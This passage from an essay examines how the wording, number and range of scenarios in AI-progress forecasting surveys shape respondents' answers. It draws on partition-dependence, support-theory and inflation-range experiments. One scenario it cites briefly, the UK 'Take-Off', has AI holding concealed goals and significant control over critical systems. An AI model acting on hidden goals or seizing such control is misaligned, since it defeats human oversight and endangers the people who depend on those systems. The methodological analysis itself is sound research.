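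An author who expects fast progress can easily mistake their own pessimistic forecast for the lowest possible outcome, so the more confident they are, the higher they set the lowest scenario. An author who expects slow progress may write the no-progress scenario from memory and describe AI that is less capable than current systems.

### The fastest future

The author also has to decide whether the most advanced scenario should be AI that does professional work well, AI that matches people at everything, or something beyond both. Human-level AI is easier to describe because readers know what people can do. But a set that stops there groups respondents who expect capable digital employees with those who expect something vastly more intelligent than any person.

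Hobbs and colleagues compromise by writing a "Progress accelerates" scenario in which AI reaches human level in cognitive abilities but not in robotics, and by describing AGI and superintelligence as separate variants. CFG's set extends to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an increasing rate.

In *Take-Off*, the Government Office for Science's fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and also has concealed goals and significant control over critical systems. This combination is reasonable for testing whether policies could cope with a crisis, but as a survey option it would not suit a respondent who expects equally capable AI that does what people want.

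An author who expects fast progress may make superintelligence the most advanced scenario, which moves human-level AI towards the middle of the set and makes it look like a moderate prediction. An author who expects slow progress may stop at a competent office assistant because anything more sounds to them like science fiction, or may add so many feats to the fastest scenario that hardly anyone could choose it.

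### How many scenarios to offer

Three scenarios are quick to read, but the middle one can look like the safe answer, a problem that a set of four avoids because it has no middle. Five or more allow finer distinctions but take longer to read. The way a set divides the possibilities can itself influence the answers.

What the extra scenarios distinguish also matters. Of the five scenarios in the UK set, two describe slowing progress, two describe continuing progress and one describes a take-off. The scenarios within each pair differ in matters such as job losses and who controls the technology. A survey about AI's abilities that used all five as options would have two options each for slowing and continuing progress, and only one for acceleration.

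Authors' expectations can also enter when they reduce many possible futures to a few. For an earlier version of its set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed 19 that it considered implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The current set relies on a similar judgement. It generally assumes that organisations will use AI more as it becomes more capable, although the office concedes that very capable AI could coexist with low use.

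Authors also tend to see finer differences in the futures they take seriously. An author who expects fast progress will want separate scenarios for AGI, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion, while one who expects slow progress will want to distinguish a plateau from a funding crisis and a collapse in public trust.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used a single scenario in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. After two open questions about how AI might speed up AI research, the interviewer asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, and how it compared with what they envisioned. Participants who didn't know it heard a short description. In the scenario, AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence during 2027,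 first working under human researchers and finally improving itself faster than people can follow. The protocol included no slower scenario for comparison.

People who are shown a single scenario can end up judging their own views against it. Someone who expects the same changes to take five times as long may sound cautious next to *AI 2027*, although superintelligence within five years of AGI would still be very fast. A vivid account can also make one path easier to imagine than alternatives that nobody has described. Either effect could have carried over to the questions about feedback loops, intelligence explosions and risks, which all came later in the interview. Participants who had read *AI 2027* were also reacting to a much longer text than those who heard the summary.

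Participants had given their own expectations before they heard the description, which offered some protection against its influence. The interviewer also asked whether they were sceptical of parts of the intelligence explosion idea, and academics expressed more doubt than researchers at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. There is no evidence that the description caused this result, but some influence can't be ruled out because no comparison group heard a slower scenario.

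### Abilities bundled together

An author who combines software, novels and dishwashing in one scenario assumes that AI will reach the stated level in each at about the same time. The author therefore has to forecast how fast AI will progress in each ability relative to the others before respondents make their own forecasts.

Bundling several abilities into one scenario makes sense because abilities share some causes, such as computing power and better algorithms, and because a policymaker needs a picture of a whole world. But even five abilities at three levels make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a set of three scenarios describes only three of them. Respondents who expect any of the other 240 must decide for themselves which scenario is closest.

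Their method can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that a respondent gives software, novels and household robots a 30% chance each of reaching the level in the fastest scenario. If the three always advance together, the whole description has a 30% chance of coming true. If they advance independently, the chance is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

Another respondent also thinks they are independent, but chooses the fastest scenario as soon as at least two of the three abilities reach its level. The chance of that is

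3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

All three answers rest on the same forecast for each ability.

The experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues expected faster gains in mathematics, programming and digital agents than in robotics, creativity and long-term planning. The OECD scenarios keep some of this unevenness. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI can answer science questions that take an expert a day, but fails more often than not at computer-use tasks longer than 3 minutes. The main scenarios assume that the relative rates of progress across abilities stay roughly as they are now.

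Hobbs and colleagues also describe two variants of each class for readers who doubt this assumption. In one variant of "progress stalls", AI gets better at solving problems in areas such as coding and mathematics, but its other abilities don't improve. The AGI variant of "progress accelerates" differs from the main scenario only in that robots catch up. The variants bring the set to twelve futures, which suits a planning document but would exhaust survey respondents. A survey can instead ask about each ability separately, although the answers don't show which combinations people expect.

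An author who expects fast AI progress may judge AI's other abilities by its strongest one. Because AI writes good code, the author assumes that it will soon manage a kitchen, and puts a kitchen robot in even the slowest scenario. An author who expects slow progress may judge by the weakest ability instead, and add a robot plumber to the fastest scenario so that a respondent who expects superhuman software has a reason to reject it. LEAP's set has both features, so awkward combinations of abilities within a scenario need not come from a consistent bias towards one view.

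Bundles can also mix abilities with their consequences. After peer review, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from the use of AI, because AI can be widely used without reducing the number of jobs. Yet *Slow Burn* combines slower technical progress with a market correction in 2028 and considerable public opposition, and CFG's *Plateau* includes a trade war between the United States and China. Such events make a story useful for planning, but in a survey option, each one gives respondents another reason to reject a level of AI progress they otherwise expect.

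Readers also have to decide whether a scenario's examples are a complete list or samples of a general level of ability. Suppose a scenario mentions a song, a literature review and a dishwasher. A reader who treats these as a complete list will check only those three, and will judge the description false if AI writes the song and the review but breaks the plates. For a reader who treats them as samples, that failure matters less, but a failure at some task the scenario never mentions matters more. Toby Crisford seems to have treated the examples in LEAP's slow scenario as samples when he asked whether its AI assistant could solve abstract puzzles.

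If a scenario's examples are a complete list, the scenario is easier to check, but a company could satisfy it by building a machine for the one task listed, without any wider progress. Treating the examples as samples comes closer to what most authors mean by a level of AI progress, but it requires more judgement. Either reading can work if the question states which one applies. If it doesn't, an author who expects fast progress will tend to choose tasks that AI has almost mastered, from which readers may infer broad competence, and an author who expects slow progress will tend to choose well-known failures.

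### Labels

The OECD's verbs "stall", "slow", "continue" and "accelerate" describe progress relative to the recent past, whereas the adjectives "slow" and "rapid" give no speed for comparison.

The verbs "continues" and "slows" make the recent pace the default. "Progress continues" sounds like the most cautious prediction, although it describes AI that completes a month of professional work. People who expect modest, steady gains have to choose "slows", as if they were predicting a break in the trend. This wording suits an author who expects fast progress and regards the trend as normal. One who expects slow progress might call the same two scenarios "boom" and "normal progress".

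The UK set uses more colourful names, such as *Augmented Growth* and *Take-Off*. These are easy to remember in a workshop, but some sound more attractive than others. A name can also fit its scenario badly. For example, CFG's *Plateau* has two endings, and in one of them a new system makes a significant leap and sets off another wave of excitement about AI.

Labeling the scenarios with letters would avoid most of these problems. But letters would be hard to remember, and journalists reporting the results would probably invent their own labels.

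Historical comparisons work much like labels, because a precedent makes a future easier to believe. Hobbs and colleagues give a precedent for every class. An author who compared a stall to the levelling-off of airliner speeds but gave no precedent for acceleration would favour the stall, even if both descriptions were neutral.

### Who tries out the draft

Colleagues are the easiest people to ask for a review, and they know what the question is meant to measure, but they often share the author's assumptions. Technical experts can correct mistakes about AI. People similar to the intended respondents are better at finding ambiguous sentences, and critics with the opposite expectations are the most likely to notice that a possible future is missing from the set.

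CFG's staff and senior fellows worked on its scenarios, and CFG then held structured feedback sessions with an independent group of experts. Hobbs and colleagues asked nine specialists in computer science or robotics what AI would reliably achieve by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, and what evidence pointed towards or against those expectations. A larger OECD expert group reviewed their scenarios.

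Reviewers can make a scenario set more balanced in its outcomes but not in its levels of AI capability. In its new set, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from AI use and added *Augmented Growth* to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The set became more hopeful, but its lowest level of capability was still well above today's AI.

The choice of test readers can also confirm what the author already believes. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. An author who expects fast progress and tests a draft only at the companies may therefore never hear that it lacks a scenario in which progress stops. Testing only at universities may likewise leave an author who expects slow progress unaware that the fastest scenario is too slow.

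### What authors' and funders' views can show

Critics often look at who wrote and funded a survey before they look at its questions. AI Impacts, a research organisation, faced this kind of criticism over its survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the source of the median dates of 2047 and 2116. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

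Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders had links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Some researchers suspected the movement had influenced the survey's questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said people in the field were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk at the expense of other problems.

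Other critics objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen, and that the survey's scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when.

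Katja Grace, who led the research, answered both kinds of criticism. She thought it was important to know whether AI researchers were worried about existential risk, and said at least one survey should ask them. On the funding, she admitted the complaint "that we are EAs" was probably hard to prevent. But she pointed out she had written a leading piece on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and said beliefs at AI Impacts were more varied than people thought.

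Grace's reply gives some reason to doubt that her organisation had a single agenda, although it is her own account of her colleagues. It doesn't settle the objections about wording, which readers can judge without knowing who funded the survey. Dietterich's complaint, for example, depends on how the researchers used the answers. They can legitimately ask what would follow if someone built such a machine, as long as they don't present the replies as unconditional forecasts.

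Affiliation is still evidence, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join or fund organisations that prepare for it, and they may overlook the omissions described above. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. They also observe that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. An author's employer is therefore weak evidence of what that author expects, and even weaker evidence of what they wrote.

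Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose that half of all sets by fast-progress authors begin too high, compared with a quarter of those by other authors. Suppose also that a careful reading of the text finds 90% of the sets with this fault and wrongly accuses 10% of the sound ones. If a fast-progress author's set passes, the chance that it begins too high falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

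If another author's set fails, the chance rises from 25% to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%.

The author's views justified more suspicion at the start, but the text soon mattered more.

The same applies to Field and colleagues. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains researchers in AI safety, funded their interviews, and they found ten of their 25 participants through its network and other participants' recommendations. They found another seven by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion". People already interested in the idea may therefore have been overrepresented. However, they also asked participants to suggest colleagues who disagreed with them, which a reader who looked only at the funding would miss.

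An author's expectations are most useful for deciding which scenario to examine first. That is the slowest scenario if the author expects rapid progress, and the fastest if the author is a sceptic.

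## How the options offered change the answers given

A lopsided scenario set does harm mainly if it changes the answers respondents give. Researchers can test for this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, which is called a *split-ballot experiment*. Most of these experiments are about simpler subjects than the future of AI, such as the weather, television and inflation. But several of them tested choices that the author of a scenario set also has to make, including how many options to offer and where the range of options begins and ends.

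### Equal shares as a starting point

People who know little about a question often start by giving every possibility the same probability. Someone guessing which of ten unfamiliar candidates will win a competition may give each one 10%. Psychologists call this equal share an *ignorance prior*. It is a sensible starting point, but it depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they consider only whether or not one particular candidate will win, the equal share is 50%. *Partition dependence* is the tendency for people's probabilities to shift with how a question divides the possibilities into options.

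The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich produced this effect in 2003 by changing a few words. They asked one group how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and another group how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities with equal shares of 50%, while the second suggests seven with equal shares of about 14%. Across this and two similar questions, 49% of the people who read the second kind of wording answered with the smaller equal share, compared with 19% of those who read the first.

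To test whether the second wording simply makes everything sound unlikely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Counting the days gives five chances in seven, or 71%, while treating weekday and weekend as two equal options gives one in two. The second wording raised the average answer from 61% to 72%.

They also found the effect when participants had evidence to reason from. Participants read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and then read part of a letter that recommended one of them as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. When the wording of the question suggested two possibilities, an offer or no offer, the median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40%. The median was 23% when the wording suggested a choice among all the applicants.

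These groups were small, with 20 to 74 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans recruited online.

| Event | Equal share suggested by each wording | Average answer, two possibilities | Average answer, several possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% or 14% | 32% | 27% |
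| One team wins a league of seven | 50% or 14% | 28% | 25% |
| One company's shares rise most out of 30 | 50% or 3% | 20% | 18% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 57% | 67% |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 60% | 48% |

All five averages moved in the expected direction, though the effects were generally weaker than in 2003. Ding and Feldman could not rule out chance for the question about shares, and the effect on the league question was statistically significant in only one of their two tests.

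An effect on decisions also failed to replicate. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered people either $10 for certain or $50 if a particular company's shares rose more than those of 29 others. In their study, 23% took the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24% respectively, although this time nobody stood to win real money.

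Ding and Feldman call their replication "mostly successful", but FORRT's online record of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The more favourable verdict is the relevant one for surveys because the results that replicated concern the probabilities people state.

Letting people answer with a range of probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that people who gave a lower and an upper probability still tended towards giving each option an equal probability.

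### What a description brings to mind

Splitting an option can also raise its share by reminding people of reasons to believe in it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built their *support theory* of 1994 on this idea. In the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a level of support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

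*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If a question replaces A with two parts, A₁ and A₂, that cover exactly the same ground, the theory holds that their combined support is at least as great as before:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, some participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Their average answer was 58%. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which averaged 22%, 18% and 33%. The three categories cover the same deaths, but the estimates add up to 73%.

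The pull towards equal shares would also raise the total probability given to an option when a question splits it, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. If people only count the options, though, a one-line option should gain as much as a page-long one, whereas support theory implies that the details matter. An author who divides stagnation into a funding crisis, a shortage of training data and a ban on large models gives respondents three reasons to expect it, two of which they may never have considered.

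A residual option such as "less progress than any of these" is at a disadvantage because it brings very little to mind. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a list of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed some major causes from the list, respondents should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A residual option in LEAP's question would have been better than none, but the panel might still have given it less probability than they really assigned to stagnation. A scenario describing stagnation would have reduced this disadvantage.

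### The range as a hint about what is normal

Respondents can also infer from the options what the author considers normal. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group's options ranged from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. The other group's ranged from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. In the first group, 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

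Few people keep count of the hours they spend watching television, so when a survey asks, they have to estimate. Schwarz and colleagues argued that respondents use the list of answer options as information, assuming that the middle reflects what most people do and that the ends are unusual. Someone who thinks of themselves as an average viewer then picks an answer near the middle of whichever list they see.

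This comes closest to Bouchard's worry about anchoring in LEAP. A panellist who sees household robots described as "slow" progress can reasonably raise their forecast if the researchers know more than the panellist does. But the survey then partly measures the researchers' own opinion, and a reader who treats the answers as independent evidence counts that opinion twice.

Unlike partition dependence, this effect can occur even when the number of options stays the same. A survey's author could keep three scenarios, make each more ambitious, and get higher forecasts from the same panel.

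### The pull of the middle

Many people avoid the options at either end of a list, whatever those options are. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 camera, and about half chose each. When the researchers added a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The $240 camera was chosen more often, despite the extra alternative, because it had become the compromise.

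In opinion surveys, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that considerably more people take a middle position when the question offers one than when they have to volunteer it.

Neither case involves forecasting, and a respondent who divides 100% among several scenarios doesn't have to choose just one, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to LEAP. The moderate scenario there received about 49%. The panel may have thought moderate progress the most likely, and may also have been drawn to it as a compromise. The pull towards equal shares would instead lower a popular middle scenario towards a third. The pulls towards compromise and equal shares could have operated at once, and the 49% doesn't show which was stronger.

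The scenario at the end of a set also affects how often respondents choose the other scenarios. If a survey writer adds a superintelligence scenario to a set that used to end with human-level AI, human-level AI is no longer the extreme answer. Some respondents who would have hesitated to choose it may now find it easier to defend.

### Ten ranges for inflation

Central banks regularly ask people to divide 100% probability among ranges of possible inflation, which is close to what FRI asked its panel to do with scenarios. *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) tested how the choice of ranges affects the answers by surveying 1,301 Americans in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%. The control group saw the ten ranges that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York normally uses, the lowest covering everything below −12% and the highest everything above 12%. Twelve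 other groups of about 100 people saw altered versions.

Four of the groups saw the same ten ranges moved up or down.

| Version | Centre of the scale | Average inflation forecast | Probability of falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down by 12 points | −12% | −0.3% | 36% |
| Moved down by 4 points | −4% | 4.3% | 18% |
| Usual ranges | 0% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Moved up by 4 points | 4% | 6.6% | 6% |
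| Moved up by 12 points | 12% | 8.2% | 3% |

When the researchers shifted the scale, the average forecast moved by a fifth to a half as much. The exact averages depend partly on how wide the researchers assumed the open-ended ranges to be, but the probabilities of falling prices don't.

The first row of the table is very relevant to the dispute over LEAP. In that version, every range except the last described falling prices, and the last covered all inflation above zero. Someone who was sure that prices would rise could have put 100% on that last range. In the next question, 95 of the 99 people in this group said they expected prices to rise, yet on average they had just given falling prices a 36% chance.

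Under LEAP's "best matching" rule, stagnation counted as part of the slow scenario. The inflation scale also had a correct option for every belief, but respondents still spread their percentages over the other options. This shows that a set can allow an answer without making people likely to give it. It doesn't show that LEAP's experts also spread their percentages this way, because the inflation respondents were members of the public and the ranges in this version were absurd for a country with 7% inflation.

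The width of the ranges also mattered, because people used about six of the ten ranges on average whether they were wide or narrow. When Becker and colleagues doubled every width, the uncertainty implied by a typical answer rose from about 3 percentage points to 6. If people treat scenarios the same way, they will give some probability to all three no matter how far apart the author places them, and an analyst may mistake the author's spacing for the panel's uncertainty.

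Other versions kept the outer boundaries and changed only the number of ranges near the centre. Splitting the central ranges, to make 14 in total instead of 10, raised the probability respondents gave to inflation between −2% and 2% from 13% to 20%. Merging them, to make eight in total, lowered the probability given to inflation between −4% and 4% from 34% to 27%.

Germany's central bank repeated two of the tests with much larger groups in June 2022, and 4,094 households gave usable answers. The effects were similar to those in the United States. Moving the scale up by 4 points cut the probability of falling prices to 0.52 times its usual level, compared with 0.63 in the American test. Splitting the central ranges multiplied the probability of inflation between −2% and 2% by 1.54, compared with 1.57.

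After the question with the altered scales, Becker and colleagues asked whether prices would rise or fall, and then asked for a single figure. Moving the scale did not significantly change either answer, which suggests that the ranges had mainly distorted how people expressed their expectations rather than the expectations themselves.

This supports Tereick's proposal to compare LEAP's scenario answers with the rest of the survey. But it also suggests that the scenario answers may be biased even if the other answers are not.

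Asking the same question every year doesn't fully solve the problem either, because, as Becker and colleagues point out, the distortion can change over time. The same could happen with a fixed scenario set, because its slowest scenario comes closer to the present as AI improves. Part of any change in the panel's answers might then come from this rather than from a change in the panel's view of the future.

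### How far experts are affected

LEAP's respondents know far more about AI than most people know about inflation, and Murphy described the panel as sophisticated enough to understand the scenario question. Knowledge seems to reduce the effect of the options offered, but not consistently.

In 2005 Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen published five studies of partition dependence. They found that people who knew more about the subject were less inclined to spread probability equally across the options. But leading experts in decision analysis, a field that includes methods for eliciting probabilities, were still susceptible to this bias.

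Becker and colleagues expected the scale to have less influence on people with more education, better financial knowledge or an awareness of the Federal Reserve's inflation target, but they found little evidence of this. They also cite a 2022 study of professional economic forecasters by Glas and Hartmann. When the forecasters' survey halved the width of its ranges, the forecasters used only slightly more ranges than before, so their stated uncertainty fell noticeably.

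Ding and Feldman describe a related result from recruitment. When job applicants are sorted by a criterion such as gender, nationality or university, people tend to select a more varied group on that criterion. Feng and colleagues found this even among experienced human resources professionals. These professionals were making a choice rather than a forecast, but selecting applicants was a familiar part of their job.

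None of these studies tested superforecasters, who might do better because they have practised putting numbers on uncertain events. LEAP's AI experts have the advantage of knowing the subject, but most of them probably know some parts of it much better than others. A single scenario can cover novels, laboratories and dishwashers, and a specialist in language models may have little more than a guess about robots. Where experts are guessing, the options could influence them as much as they influence anyone else.

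### A formula for the pull towards equal shares

A simple formula can give an idea of how much partition dependence might matter in a scenario set. Let *q* be the probability that a respondent would give an option after careful thought, *n* the number of options and *λ* (lambda) the strength of the pull towards equal shares. If *λ* is 0 there is no pull, and if it is 1 the respondent gives every option the same share. Then

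reported share = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*)*q*.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of the same form, which combines the support for an event with a prior belief.

The experiments above give rough values for *λ*. If two versions of a question suggest different equal shares, the average answers should differ by *λ* times the difference between those shares. In Ding and Feldman's question about the job applicant, the equal shares were 50% and 10%, a difference of 40 points, and the average answers differed by 12.4 points, so *λ* is about 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.04 for their question about shares and 0.47 for the one about weekdays.

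The inflation experiment gives similar values of *λ*. In the usual version, six of the ten ranges (60%) lay between −8% and 8%, compared with two of the six ranges (33%) in a shorter version. People gave this span 9.6 percentage points less probability in the six-range version, so *λ* is about 0.36. The version with eight ranges gives 0.53.

Evidently, no single value of *λ* applies to everyone and every question. The illustration below assumes that *λ* is 0.3, but nobody has measured it for scenarios about AI.

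The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. With three options and a *λ* of 0.3, each scenario receives 10 percentage points from the pull alone. Subtracting these and dividing the rest by 0.7 gives the implied beliefs. For the slow scenario, that is

(38.6 − 10) / 0.7 = 40.9%.

Suppose the survey had offered a fourth option. Each option would then receive 7.5 points from the pull, and the two options at the end the author had split would receive 15 between them.

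| | Slow or less | Moderate | Rapid or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported with three options | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Implied belief if *λ* = 0.3 | 40.9% | 53.4% | 5.7% |
| With a separate "stagnation" option | 43.6% | 44.9% | 11.5% |
| With an extra option at the rapid end instead | 36.1% | 44.9% | 19.0% |

Although the economists hold the same beliefs in every row, an author who adds a "stagnation" scenario can report that 43.6% expect slow progress or less, and one who adds a "superintelligence" scenario can report that 19.0% expect rapid progress or more.

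In a set of three scenarios, splitting one in two raises its combined total by *λ*/6, whatever people believe. This is 5 percentage points in this example, but it would be less than 2 if *λ* were 0.1 and more than 8 if *λ* were 0.5. The increase is proportionally larger for less popular scenarios, so 5 points would raise the slow total by about an eighth and the rapid total by more than a third.

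An unpopular scenario can also look more popular than it is. In the example, 10 of the 14 points for rapid progress come from the pull, and the economists' real belief is below 6%. A critic can't replace the published figure with this one, though, because no one can work out *λ* from the answers to a single version of a question. The economists' averages fit any *λ* from 0 to 0.42, above which the implied belief in rapid progress would be negative.

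If the pull affects predicted votes in the same way as probabilities, the formula with a *λ* of 0.3 implies that a separate stagnation option in LEAP would have raised the experts' total for slow progress or less from 28% to 33%. This supports Bouchard's point that the missing option mattered, although 5 points wouldn't have changed the overall result.

But partition dependence can't explain the larger bias that Bouchard suspected. With three options, it draws every answer towards 33.3%. The invented panel B believed that slow progress or less had a 55% chance but reported 28%. Partition dependence could have lowered its answer no further than 33.3%, and only if the panel had ignored its own beliefs. In LEAP's case, it would have raised the slow share, since 28% is already below a third. If the scenarios moved the panel as far as Bouchard feared, they must have done so in another way, most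 likely by making a certain level of progress seem normal.

### Wording experiments on AI forecasts

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts deliberately asked AI researchers about the same topics in different ways. The dates they gave are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between them still show how much researchers' answers can depend on the way a question is asked.

The best-known difference is between asking about tasks and asking about occupations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Answers to the two questions differed widely in all three of the team's surveys.

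| Survey | Even chance that machines can do all tasks | Even chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so one might expect the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations to be close together. Bouchard cited the gap between them as an enormous effect of changing a single word. Murphy replied that people can reasonably disagree about whether automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations.

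The questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Participants who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while those who answered about occupations did not. The second group had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do. Concentrating on the hardest case might easily make full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention another possible explanation, that people think of occupations as including physical work, or imagine that firms must adopt the machines.

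Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. The gap is good evidence that two questions that seem interchangeable can produce very different answers, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

Their other comparison is cleaner because the event and its definition stayed the same. Half the participants received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for AI to have each chance of reaching the milestone. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability for each. For machines that can do all tasks, the first group's answers implied an even chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The researchers had found the same pattern in their earlier surveys. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they combined the two.

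The periods may have acted as a hint, like Schwarz's lists. Someone who sees 50 years among the options may infer that a long wait is normal. Or people may be reluctant to give a very high probability to anything, even for a distant date. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

The 17-year difference between the two versions is larger than the 13-year fall since 2022 in the combined forecast for all tasks, which attracted attention when the survey came out. The two formats didn't cause that fall, because AI Impacts had used both in each survey. But a reader who compared a date from a survey that offered fixed periods with one from a survey that offered fixed probabilities might mistake the effect of the format for a dramatic change of opinion.

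The wording of the question also affected forecasts of extreme harm. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

FRI found a much larger difference in a 2023 study. Asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent answered 5%. When FRI instead asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is about 750,000 times the second. Bouchard doesn't say who answered, but the respondents were members of the public rather than AI experts or superforecasters.

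This is the result that Murphy put down to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. LEAP was meant to concentrate on middling ones.

The objection is largely right about the size of the effect. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001%, and many people will write 1% instead. By the formula above, even a weak pull towards equal shares would produce such an overestimate. With two possibilities and a *λ* of 0.1, a person who considers extinction practically impossible reports 5%. That error is only 5 percentage points, but it is very large as a ratio. The same 5 points would move LEAP's slow scenario from 28% to 33%, so its shares are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of thousands.

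Hints remain a problem even with Murphy's distinction. The lightning example gave respondents a point of comparison, which may have led some to give lower odds than they would have unprompted. LEAP's scenarios also provide points of comparison, but these should shift middling probabilities by a much smaller proportion.

None of these experiments varied LEAP's scenarios, so they can't show how much the scenarios moved the panel's answers. The inflation study comes closest in form, but it used numerical ranges and surveyed the public. The AI Impacts study surveyed people with the right expertise, but its questions were about dates. To find out whether LEAP's experts resemble panel A or panel B, FRI would have to show some of them a set whose slowest scenario is slower than the current one. The framing tests that Murphy promised could do this.

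## What the reported percentages measure

Even if the wording of LEAP's scenarios had no effect on the panel, the 28% for slow progress and the 23% for rapid progress would still be hard to interpret, because they are predictions of how a panel will vote. Most readers want to know how likely the experts think each scenario is.

### Three quantities

A scenario question can produce at least three different numbers. The *literal probability* is the chance that the world will turn out roughly as a scenario describes. The *best-match probability* is the chance that the scenario will match the outcome better than the others offered, even if it fits badly. The *expected vote share* is the percentage of a panel that a respondent expects to choose the scenario.

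Suppose a survey's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios have AI completing tasks of 40, 160 and 640 hours in 2030, and one respondent has these beliefs.

| Longest task in 2030 | Her probability | Closest scenario, by ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 hours | 20% | Slow |
| 20 to 80 hours | 15% | Slow |
| 80 to 320 hours | 45% | Moderate |
| 320 to 1,280 hours | 15% | Rapid |
| Over 1,280 hours | 5% | Rapid |

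Suppose also that a scenario counts as literally true if AI ends up within a factor of two of its figure. Finally, the respondent expects 70% of the panel to choose the closest scenario and the rest to split evenly between the other two, since experts often disagree about what AI can do. Her expected vote share for the rapid scenario is then

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 26%.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
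|---|---|---|---|
| Literal probability | 15% | 45% | 15% |
| Best-match probability | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Expected vote share | 34% | 40% | 26% |

All three rows describe the same beliefs. The literal probabilities add up to only 75% because she gives a 25% chance to outcomes outside the set. The best-match rule assigns that 25% to the end scenarios. The moderate scenario lies between the other two, so it covers only outcomes between 80 and 320 hours. With no scenarios beyond them, "slow" covers everything below 80 hours, including a standstill or a decline, and "rapid" covers everything above 320 hours.

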